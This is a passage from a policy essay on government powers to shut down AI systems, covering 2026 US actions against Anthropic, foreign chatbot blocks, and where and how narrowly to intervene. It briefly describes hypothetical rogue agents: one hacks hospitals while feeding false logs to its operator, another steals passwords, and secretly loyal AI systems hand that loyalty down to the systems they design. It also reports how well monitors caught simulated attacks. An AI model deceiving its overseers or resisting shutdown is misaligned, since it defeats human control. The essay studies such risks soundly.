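Those doubts gained some support in January 2026, when the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House had little reason to pass it if Commerce already had that power, although legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm an existing power. The bill had not become law when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June. In November Commerce covered part of the same ground by regulation. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to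 American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, aimed at customers who get round the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. The rule concerns the hardware used to train and run models, which is a separate matter from whether a foreigner exports anything by chatting with a finished model.

The first challenge to the June order came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers. The company employs developers in Canada who lost access to the models they worked with. It sued in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. It also relied on the major questions doctrine,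 under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

Commerce lifted the order a week later. Judges are usually reluctant to rule on an order that no longer exists, so the suit may never settle whether Commerce had the power to issue it. In late July, Rasser still described the law as unsettled. An official can therefore use a legally doubtful power for 18 days, withdraw the order before a court rules, and use the power again later. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, which was probably the quickest way to get its models back, so there might have been no suit if the company had been the only party able to bring one.

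### Effects on defenders and allies

Several allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access too, but the order blocked it within days. The partial restoration on 26 June covered only American organisations, so foreign defenders waited longest for access, even though the order was meant to stop foreign attackers from using Mythos.

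A presidential memorandum of 5 June, cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, instructed US national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their personnel depend on. A week later, the government made Anthropic disable a system that US allies depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight".

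Rostoum and Rasser both expect such episodes to push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which cost less and are outside American control. It is unclear how many customers moved, and 18 days is little time to replace a supplier. But even a short outage can convince a government choosing software for the next decade that it should have a second source. If the allies do turn to models that the United States cannot switch off, the next order to cut off a model will give less protection, even when the danger is real.

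### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the government began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the terms allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

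Anthropic refused in public. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, making it the first American company to receive that label.

The Pentagon had a real concern, because a military cannot easily plan around a supplier that may object to how it uses a product. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, but it did much more than that. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires, and exceeded its authority under the first of the two statutes.

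Lin's finding about motive rests on what officials wrote and did at the time. Their only justification for the three actions was a four-page memorandum, which they produced after taking two of them. It relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after installation. The government later abandoned that claim, leaving only a loss of "trust", which officials attributed partly to the company's hostility in the press. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security, and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin called this an "empty invocation of national security".

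The first statute contained safeguards, but officials skipped them. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, note that the official named in the regulations had supplied no risk assessment and that nobody had made a reasoned finding about less intrusive measures. An independent court found these omissions. It had suspended the government's measures in March, and it made that relief permanent in August. It also cancelled the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out the president's instruction.

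Lin's ruling did not affect the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, because only the federal appeals court in Washington may review it. On 25 September that court upheld the designation two to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, and it rejected the free speech and due process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

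The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The statute refers to actions that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority reasoned that "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, and thought that a contractor openly enforcing its terms was not engaged in it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA's members have an interest in that view, but Henderson reached much the same conclusion.

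The majority's reading is also hard to reconcile with kill switch proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a developer to remain able to stop its own model. If controlling a product and declining to supply it are enough to make a company a supply chain risk, that ability could be held against the developer. Exempting the government's copies would solve the problem for the Pentagon but have the same drawback as Iran's exemptions for officials.

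On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold in San Francisco since April, waiting for the Washington case. Lin's August judgment was still in force when the Washington court ruled, so Anthropic had won under one statute and lost under the other over essentially the same conduct. A legislature that creates a new shutdown power should check which older powers overlap with it, because an official who loses in court under one law may still be able to use another.

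### Blocks in other countries

Governments elsewhere have mostly restricted access to chatbots within their own countries. Three of these cases involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also posts replies on his social network, X.

| Case | What users lost | Legal basis and stated reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT | Emergency order under EU data protection law | About four weeks, to 28 April |
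| Turkey, July 2025 | About 50 of Grok's posts | Court order to protect public order, after insults to the president and others | No end date |
| Indonesia, January 2026 | Grok | Ministerial regulation of 2020 on online services; sexual deepfakes | About three weeks |
| Malaysia, January 2026 | Grok | Communications law of 1998; sexual deepfakes | 12 days |
| China, June 2025 | Photo recognition in several chatbots | No published order; companies cited fairness in exams | Exam hours over four days |

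Italy's restriction of ChatGPT is the easiest of these actions to defend. The data protection authority objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on people's personal data and did not check users' ages. It published its reasons, then a list of changes that would end the restriction, and OpenAI restored the service after making enough of them. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the measure excessive, and he was partly right, because the authority restricted the service almost two weeks before setting out its detailed conditions. As with Anthropic, the effect was broader than the official order. The authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company complied by closing ChatGPT to the whole country.

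Turkey's order covered the least material and is the hardest to justify. Grok had produced vulgar insults about President Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Kemal Atatürk. Turkish law makes insulting the president a crime, and the European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that a conviction under that law violated freedom of expression. A government may have good reason to act against abuse of private people, but the missing safeguard here was a law that protects criticism of the people in power. Although a judge approved the Grok order, courts can do little to prevent censorship when the statute they apply requires it.

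Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks on Grok fall in between. People were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent, a serious harm with identifiable victims. Malaysia's regulator sent the company two notices before blocking the service, and both countries restored access after receiving assurances. The dispute is over whether the blocks were proportionate, because they also took a general chatbot away from people who had never made such an image. Disabling the image tool would have been enough, but only the company could do that, and a government at the border can block a whole service more easily than one feature. The blocking power could also spread beyond its original purpose, a risk known as function creep. Indonesia's regulation covers sexual abuse but also content that disturbs public order, so officials could use it against a chatbot that describes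 a protest.

The Chinese measure was technically the best tailored of these measures. During the national university entrance exam, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot switched off the features that let a student photograph a question and receive an answer. Other functions stayed up, and the restriction had a predictable end. It did far less harm than the internet shutdowns some countries have used to stop cheating. Yet no regulator published an order, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies volunteered, followed an instruction or guessed what officials wanted. Few people would object to any of these during an exam, but the same companies could disable a feature just as quietly in the week of a protest, and users would have no order to challenge.

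## Deciding whether a government should hold a switch at all

A legislature that wants somebody to be able to stop a dangerous AI system has four choices. It can require nothing, require companies to keep a switch that only they control, let officials order a company to use its switch, or give officials a switch of their own.

| Who holds the switch | When the company is wrong about a danger | When the government is wrong |
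|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to | The system keeps running if the company will not or cannot stop it. Officials improvise with other laws. | Officials have no dedicated power to misuse, but they can stretch older ones. |
| The company alone | A working switch exists, but somebody must persuade the company to use it. | Officials can ask or threaten, and the company can refuse. |
| The company, under government orders | An order overrides the company's judgement, though its staff must still carry it out. | The company must obey, but it knows about the order and can sue. |
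| The government directly | Officials can stop the system even if the company refuses. | Nobody outside the government need know in advance. A thief with the right credentials has the same power. |

A company can also make the opposite mistake and cut off customers who have done nothing dangerous. None of the four choices prevents that.

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the switch with the company and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use. A British proposal, Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, goes further. It would let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system it runs, when AI has contributed to a security failure that poses a catastrophic risk. Officials could also turn systems off themselves if they reasonably believed that an operator had broken the accompanying rules or "may be about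 to", so an operator could lose control of its machines before it had refused an order.

A government switch adds less than it might seem, because police with legal authority can already enter a data centre and cut its power. A remote switch would save some hours and leave fewer witnesses, but an honest official needs only the saved hours. Those hours could matter in the kind of attack imagined in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a group of lawyers and technologists. In it, a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. An order to the company would fail because its staff are locked out. But a government switch that ran through the same servers would probably fail too, and somebody would still have to cut the electricity.

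### Why companies might fail to stop

The main argument for a government switch is that companies have reasons to keep a dangerous system running. Stopping it loses a company revenue immediately and may send customers to a rival, while other people bear most of the harm if it continues. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI, points out that the heads of the leading companies have publicly called AI an extinction risk. They keep building it because each expects that someone else would otherwise build it more dangerously. They would lose that excuse if an official could stop all of them at once.

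ControlAI also argues that companies act too slowly on problems with one another's systems. A developer who notices something wrong with a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach and convince the right people. A regulator with evidence of an emergency at several companies would have no established way to stop them all at once. The sponsors of the American bill stress the danger from the systems themselves, which they say can "go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways, or even resist human intervention".

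The July incident shows that companies can miss each other's problems, but requiring them to report incidents to a common body would address that without a switch. A government order becomes necessary only when a company knows about the danger and refuses to act. The closest case in 2026 is Fable 5, which Anthropic declined to fix or withdraw, according to a disputed government claim.

The case for the power therefore rests mostly on its value as insurance. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who made a similar proposal in the House of Lords, called it a "vital safety net", as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. It is reasonable to insure against something that has not happened yet, especially when the companies' own leaders say it could. But governments have conflicts of interest too. The Pentagon was a customer in a contract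 dispute with Anthropic when it declared the company a security risk. In June, Commerce acted within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak, so speed was not the difficulty.

A switch is also of little use if it fails when needed. ControlAI proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not take part. Sobel's amendment would also require regular exercises, but only to check that an operator can receive and carry out an order. A full drill would be a better test, and it would reveal which hospitals and emergency services cannot manage without AI for five minutes. Officials should know that before they order a longer shutdown.

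### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected these proposals on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about superhuman AI, agreed that a British switch would do little to protect people from systems built in the United States. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, adds that the government considers companies responsible for developing AI safely.

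The Cabinet Office is right that Britain cannot stop a model running in Texas, but Britain could stop one in a British data centre or disconnect an American agent that was damaging a British hospital's records. A local switch is useful against several of the emergencies in Sobel's amendment, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, because the harm would be local. The Cabinet Office's objection is much weaker in the United States, whose companies run many of the most capable models. The objection also concerns only whether a switch would work, and the government's stated reasons did not include the risk that a minister might abuse it.

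The government was meanwhile seeking a broader power in the same bill. Its amendments, printed in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister direct providers of essential services to stop using, remove or disable another company's products. The minister would have to consider that the products could pose a risk to national security and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be British or foreign. The text does not mention AI, but it does not exclude an AI model that a hospital or power company uses.

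The minister would have to consult the people affected by those directions, give reasons and publish a notice. The minister could waive any of these duties by deciding that national security required it, and could forbid the recipient to reveal that a direction existed. Parliament would still receive an annual count of the directions. Sobel's amendment would have required a report to Parliament, with reasons, within seven days of a shutdown order. Britain may therefore reject a narrow AI power with public reporting and acquire a broad power over suppliers that it can use in secret.

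The government has since become more worried about AI but has not changed its position on a switch. On 30 November, Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He called for an international agreement under which people could tell when a system was going wrong and "step in", but he did not say who would do so or with what power. He also promised to pass the bill that contains the wider directions.

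### American objections

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, objected to the June export order because officials had acted on a third party's claim, without published criteria or notice. It warned that such an order becomes a tool any president can use against an "inconvenient" company. It also doubted that export controls could work on a cloud service. Inspectors can check whether chips reached their destination, but an American can query a model and email the answer abroad in seconds.

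These are good reasons to oppose improvised orders but weaker reasons to oppose a statute. R Street itself asks for "durable and predictable" frameworks, and a law with published criteria would come closer to that than a letter sent on a Friday evening. A sceptic could reply that a statute would make shutdowns respectable. Officials hesitate to use a power of doubtful legality because they may lose in court, and a clear law would make them less hesitant.

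The Washington Examiner piece objects to the switch itself. It calls for rigorous testing, secure design and resilient infrastructure, and argues that a mandated switch would create new risks for the infrastructure it is supposed to protect. Testing and a switch are compatible, just as a factory can have both safety inspections and an emergency stop. The argument about new risks is harder to dismiss, because the United States has already had a long debate about whether companies should build in a capability for the government's use.

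### The Clipper chip and the stop button

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen if they had a warrant or similar authority. Each chip had its own key, split between two government agencies that would release their halves together when an investigator showed that authority. With every call, the chip sent data that let the police identify the chip and recover the key for that call.

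In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around this. The chip checked that the block was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then make an encrypted call that the police could not decode. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the plan had failed by 1996.

When officials revived the idea of guaranteed police access two decades later, fifteen computer scientists and security experts argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They warned that it would undo good practice, such as deleting each key as soon as a conversation ends. They also argued that it would add complexity, and so more flaws, and would concentrate keys where attackers could steal them all at once. They asked how a company could give access to one government and refuse the next.

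Critics' most serious objection to giving governments decryption keys hardly applies to a stop button. Someone who steals a key can read years of private messages without the victims finding out, and nobody can make those messages secret again. Stealing the means to stop a model doesn't expose what users wrote. It lets the thief cause an outage, which everyone notices and the operator can usually end by restarting the system. Adding a stop button also doesn't weaken the system the way adding government access weakens encryption, because a company that hosts a model can already turn it off.

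This holds only for a button that stops everything. To cut off one person, or everybody of one nationality, a company must know who its users are, and a government that wants selective shutdowns will soon want a list of them. Narrow measures do less damage when an order is mistaken, but they require more surveillance. A designer can limit that surveillance by having the company cut off accounts based on their activity, which it can already see, without asking for the owners' names.

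The objection about concentrated targets applies here almost unchanged. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network to listen to the calls of about a hundred people, including the prime minister. A channel through which a government could stop every leading model would also attract hostile states, especially one about to start a war. The danger is greatest if officials operate the switch directly. If they must send an order to each company instead, an attacker has to deceive staff at every company, and those staff can call the ministry to check.

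An American company that builds a fast way to obey Washington will find it harder to tell another government that no such thing is possible. The company can still refuse, but it may have staff in that country whom the police can arrest.

Clipper is only partial evidence of function creep, because hardly anyone used it. The administration called the scheme voluntary, yet according to documents EPIC later obtained, security officials had concluded by 1993 that it would work only if the law made it compulsory. The wiretap law of 1994 is a better example. It required telephone companies to make their networks able to intercept calls, but exempted information services such as email. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband and internet telephony, and a court upheld the extension the following year. The commission had a plausible reason, since people were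 moving their calls to the internet. The use of an AI switch could expand in the same way, from catastrophic risks to fraud and then to anything else people do with chatbots, with a plausible reason each time.

### Could control of computing make tyranny permanent?

Some opponents of strict compute controls fear that the controls could lead to permanent tyranny, not just occasional abuse. They argue that if AI is as powerful as supporters of the controls believe, whoever decides who may compute will hold more power than any earlier government. A ruler who took over such a system could use it to prevent any rival from ever arising. They add that a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction because it might involve vast suffering, and that now is a bad time to take the risk because democracies are already weakening.

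ControlAI thinks that governments can control computing power much as they control uranium, and that a cap on the largest uses would not affect 99% of useful AI development. Its critics reply that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and nobody needs to watch what people do with the electricity, whereas AI chips have countless legitimate uses. To find dangerous uses, a regulator might have to inspect everybody's work, and the critics know of no technique that would identify those uses while keeping the rest private.

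Controls on AI create risks of their own, which supporters often leave out when they describe the choice as one between a small delay and a large risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control regime lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 3% but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 4%. The total chance of either disaster rises from 6% to 7%, so the regime does more harm than good if tyranny is at least as bad as extinction. Nobody knows the real numbers, and small changes in them would reverse the answer.

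The danger of a shutdown power depends partly on how much it covers. A worldwide limit on computing requires inspections of places such as university computer rooms, while an order to stop one model in a few known data centres does not. The worldwide limit would probably also have to tighten, because developers can reach the same ability with less computing power as methods improve. A cap that affects only a few giant projects today would have to reach smaller laboratories later, even if every official acted in good faith. A legislature can avoid much of this danger by creating a power to stop particular systems without creating a general permit system for computing.

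### Coups with a switch and without one

A government switch could help a would-be dictator, but so could not having one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, explains how a very small group might use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. Rulers have always depended on people such as soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and civil servants, who can refuse to work. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI would no longer need their consent.

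Forethought describes two further dangers. The head of an AI company could build systems that seem to follow the law but are secretly loyal to him, and have them pass that loyalty on to the systems they design. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack the army's machines. All these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and replacing soldiers and civil servants also depends on governments deploying it widely.

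A government that alone could shut down AI models could more easily gain exclusive access to capable AI. Its president could have better AI than everybody else without building a better model, by switching off the models used by the opposition, the courts and the press while keeping his own running. This is a reason to follow Forethought's advice to spread capable AI among several independent parties, and to be wary of any power that can cut them all off at once.

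But Forethought notes that once a coup has begun, strikes and civil disobedience might fail because the usurper's AI could do the strikers' work. Shutting down that AI might then be the only equivalent of a strike left, and his opponents could not do it if there were no switch or if only he and his circle controlled it. A safeguard against coups would therefore have to cover the government's own AI and be partly controlled by people whom the head of government cannot dismiss.

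Most current proposals target companies, so they address only some of these cases. A government shutdown power could stop a chief executive whose models were helping him take over the state, but not a president who already commanded both the models and the minister who signs shutdown orders. An army also has good reason to resist an outside switch on its weapons, because an enemy might capture the switch. Some protection would have to come from rules about what the military may automate.

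### When a statute is better than an informal power

Few governments start with no power at all. The United States took two models offline worldwide with an export letter, and many governments can put pressure on companies through licences and contracts. A legislature should compare a new statute with what officials can already do. The existing informal power is worse than a bounded statutory one when all four of these conditions hold:

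- Officials can already stop the service in practice. If they cannot, the statute creates a danger where there was none.
- The statute replaces the older powers for this purpose, so that an official who cannot meet its test may not use export law instead.
- A court or another body outside the official's control can enforce the limits while an order is still in force.
- The statute makes companies build only what its authorised orders need. A legislature can repeal a safeguard in an afternoon, and the equipment will still be there.

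Even then, officials will probably use a clear power more often than a doubtful one. The June order lasted 18 days. If a statute ended wrongful orders of the same breadth within three days, the public would lose more days of service only if officials issued more than six of them for every one they would have issued informally. If a statute merely made the 18-day order lawful, every additional order of that length would add to the days lost.

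The United States clearly meets the first condition but only partly meets the third. A judge suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within weeks, but the export order ended before any court ruled on it. Congress could meet the second by barring the use of export letters to stop models that Americans host domestically. As drafted, the AI Kill Switch Act fails the fourth, because it demands an ability to suspend users that goes far beyond its emergency orders. With those changes, a power to order companies to stop would be safer than the present arrangement.

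Britain has less informal power over models that run abroad, so a statute would add more to its ministers' powers. That changes if Parliament approves the wider directions on suppliers. A narrow AI power would then be an improvement for essential services, but only if ministers had to use it instead of the secret power.

Where judges answer to the ruler, a legislature should not create a government power to shut down AI systems, however carefully it writes the limits, because the ruler would gain a working switch and a legal excuse for using it. The alternative is to let only the company control the switch and require it to report incidents. This makes it more likely that a dangerous system will keep running, but in such a country that is probably the smaller risk, at least until AI systems are more dangerous than the officials who would hold the switch.

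## Choosing where in the system to intervene

An order to stop an AI system can take effect at many points, from one user's account down to the power line that feeds a data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort these points into levels and ask who has technical control of each. Every level offers narrow and broad measures. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or thousands. The table below builds on their approach and adds how useful each level would be to a censor. The speeds are rough and assume that whoever controls the level is willing to act. In the table, a "cloud tenant" is one customer's separate share of a cloud company's machines.

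| Level | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it breaks | Use to a censor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Developer, or a company reselling the model | Seconds to minutes | The lawful work of everyone who shares the account | Very high: silences chosen people, and few others notice |
| Model feature | Developer | Minutes to hours | Every lawful use of the feature | High: can remove a topic and look like a product change |
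| Whole model | Developer, or whoever hosts a copy | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model | Moderate: punishes a developer, but all users notice |
| Cloud tenant | Cloud company | Minutes to hours | The tenant's websites, email and files | High against one organisation, such as a newspaper |
| Chip or data centre | Data centre's operator | Minutes for staff on site | Other customers' work on the same machines | Low against individuals, but can ruin a company |
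| Network | Internet providers and exchanges | Hours through a single gateway, longer through many companies | Everything else on the blocked connections | High: can isolate a province or a country |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Slow, because backup power takes over | Possibly homes and hospitals on the same lines | Low: expensive and obvious |

### When the developer cannot act

The developer usually has the fastest and most precise measures, so the lower levels matter mainly when it cannot or will not use them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's private weights, trains the model further for commercial hacking work, and runs the agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while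 feeding the firm false logs. The developer cannot stop it because the licence gives it no control over the altered model or the hardware. The data centre's operator can still stop the agent by disconnecting the machines it runs on, if the operator knows which ones they are.

If the operator refuses to shut down the agent, American officials would probably need a court order, which takes time. They could also try to cut the data centre's network connections, but they would have to reach many private companies, and one missed connection would keep the agent online. Iran's government avoids that delay because it controls the country's single internet gateway. A country that wanted to use the network as a fast emergency stop would have to build much of what a censor needs.

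Cutting the electricity is an unreliable last resort. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and legally. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Cutting the power also achieves little if an agent can move to other machines before officials can find it and issue an order.

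### Precise measures need data about users

To suspend the right account, a company has to know which account is causing the harm. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed what the main AI providers' documents said in May 2026 about the records they keep. OpenAI kept abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, although some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period was 90 days. Anthropic could collect identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances.

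Records of what each user asked let a company stop one criminal without disturbing anyone else, but a government can also use them to find everyone who asked about a banned party. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, distinguishes the power to cut off a service from the power to make its provider hand over data. The two powers rest on different laws, but a precisely targeted shutdown depends on records that a government can obtain through the second power. A law that makes companies collect more data to target shutdowns better also gives the police more data to demand.

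Broad measures need no data on individuals, and they harm everyone, which makes abuse visible and damaging to the government. Officials who stop a model that banks, hospitals and their own supporters use will hear complaints within minutes, whereas a journalist who loses her account may not be able to show that the government was involved. This probably helps explain why national internet blackouts tend to be shorter than blocks on single services.

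This trade-off has exceptions. Disabling one feature for all users requires no information about any of them and does less damage than stopping the model. But it suits a censor who is more interested in suppressing topics than in targeting people, because a filter that blocks recipes for nerve gas works in much the same way as one that blocks questions about a massacre. A government can also target people by location instead of identity. If most members of a minority live in one province, it can deny them access by cutting off the province, which requires no user records.

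Officials can also use the threat of a broad measure to obtain a narrow one. After the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose service for everyone.

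### The least disruptive measure that works

Under a graduated response, whoever gives the order must choose the least disruptive measure that would stop the danger. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early version for developers, with five kinds of measure: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

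In one of their examples, a company raises its limit on hourly requests, and customers build agents that can run for much longer. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are destabilising a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, which still lets ordinary users access the model, but exempts customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It contacts other critical customers to discuss backup systems, and lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the attackers. The example also shows why a company should draw up its list of exemptions before an emergency, using published criteria. Officials who write the list during a crisis could use it to reward loyalty, as Iran seems to have done with its exemptions.

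Companies already use measures short of a full shutdown. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to real AI incidents, lists halting a system in one country, pausing a rollout and limiting some functions. But a company's policy may not specify when to use which measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to withdraw a model "as a last resort" without explaining what would trigger this.

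The law should therefore require officials as well as companies to choose the narrowest effective intervention. The AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives sets a weaker test, requiring only that an emergency order be "proportionate". Stopping a whole model may be proportionate to a grave attack even if suspending one account would have ended it. Chavez proposes a stricter rule for American restrictions on allies, under which the government would justify an order's breadth and choose the narrowest form that meets the concern.

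To avoid wasting hours on small measures while the harm grows, the duty could let an official go straight to a broad measure after explaining why each narrower one would fail. A dishonest official could invent those reasons, but a judge would at least have specific claims to check. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the person giving an order needs to know: where the incident comes from, which measure would disrupt least, who controls it and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. An official who doesn't know where the incident comes from cannot credibly claim that narrow measures would fail.

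A more serious problem is that this duty favours the measure a censor wants most, suspending a single critic's account, because that disrupts almost nobody. Two limits would help. An official should need evidence linking an account to the incident before considering its suspension, however little disruption that would cause. The duty should also never require a company to collect new data about its users. If existing records cannot identify the source, a brief pause for everybody may be the least disruptive measure available.

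### A worked example

Suppose a developer serves 10 million people, of whom 6 million use one model. Of those, 1.5 million use it to run code and send requests over the internet. A logistics firm has 2,000 employees on a single account, and 40 of them rely on an agent that plans deliveries. The agent has obtained the passwords of 15 hospital workers and is using them to copy patient records. The developer rents several data centres, one of which runs this agent and serves 2.5 million of the developer's users.

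| Measure | People cut off | Would it stop the misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital cancels the stolen passwords | 15, until they choose new ones | Only with those passwords; the agent can look for others |
| Developer stops the agent and cancels its access keys | 40 | Yes, but anyone else who has the passwords can still use them |
| Developer suspends the firm's account | 2,000 | Same as above |
| Developer disables code and internet requests for all users | 1.5 million | Same as above |
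| Developer stops the model | 6 million | Same as above |
| Cloud company closes the developer's tenancy | 10 million | Same as above |
| Operator shuts down the data centre | 2.5 million, plus other companies' customers | Perhaps not, if another data centre takes over the requests |

The rule selects the first two measures together, which affect 55 people. The hospital's action alone would leave the agent running, as Hugging Face's action did in July. If the agent were stopped but the hospital did nothing, anyone the agent had given passwords to could still use them. The broader measures would not prevent that either, so they would add disruption without any benefit.

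Tools for such a narrow stop already exist. According to Axios, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. Finding the right agent is harder. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors caught eight of the attacks in every run and missed 20 in every run.

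Different facts would call for a different intervention. If the agent started again under the same account, the developer would have to suspend access for all 2,000 employees until the firm found out how it had restarted. If similar agents appeared in hundreds of unrelated accounts, disabling code and internet requests for all users might be the narrowest effective measure.

Duration matters as well as the number of people affected. A ten-minute pause for 1.5 million users removes 250,000 user-hours of access, while suspending the firm's 2,000 employees for a week removes 336,000. If responders could trace and stop the agent within those ten minutes, the broad pause might do less harm than the narrow suspension. User-hours are a crude measure, because most people would hardly notice ten minutes without the feature but an ambulance dispatcher might. A rule should be based on what people lose,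 with headcounts and hours as a starting point.

### What no switch reaches

O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions in their framework "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can retrain them to remove built-in safeguards. Ansari notes that controls outside the model can survive if it runs on someone else's platform. A cloud company can therefore stop an open-weight model that it knows is running on its machines, but nobody can stop an undiscovered copy on a laptop.

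Stolen weights create the same problem, because switching off the original does nothing to the thief's copy. There are many possible places to hide a model in use, because running one takes far less computing power than training one. A government also has little power over systems abroad unless their operators depend on companies within its jurisdiction. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Off-switches did better against weaker adversaries, but he rated them adequate in only two of the nine situations to which they applied.

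These gaps weaken the safety case for a switch more than they reduce the danger of abuse. Determined attackers are the people most likely to move to a copy that nobody can stop, while hospitals, schools and newspapers will mostly stay with the convenient hosted service. As open-weight models improve, an order against a hosted model will stop fewer dangerous users but just as many lawful ones. Copies that nobody can stop also protect people whose government cuts them off unjustly, provided they have adequate hardware and downloaded the weights in time.

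### What a wider halt would need

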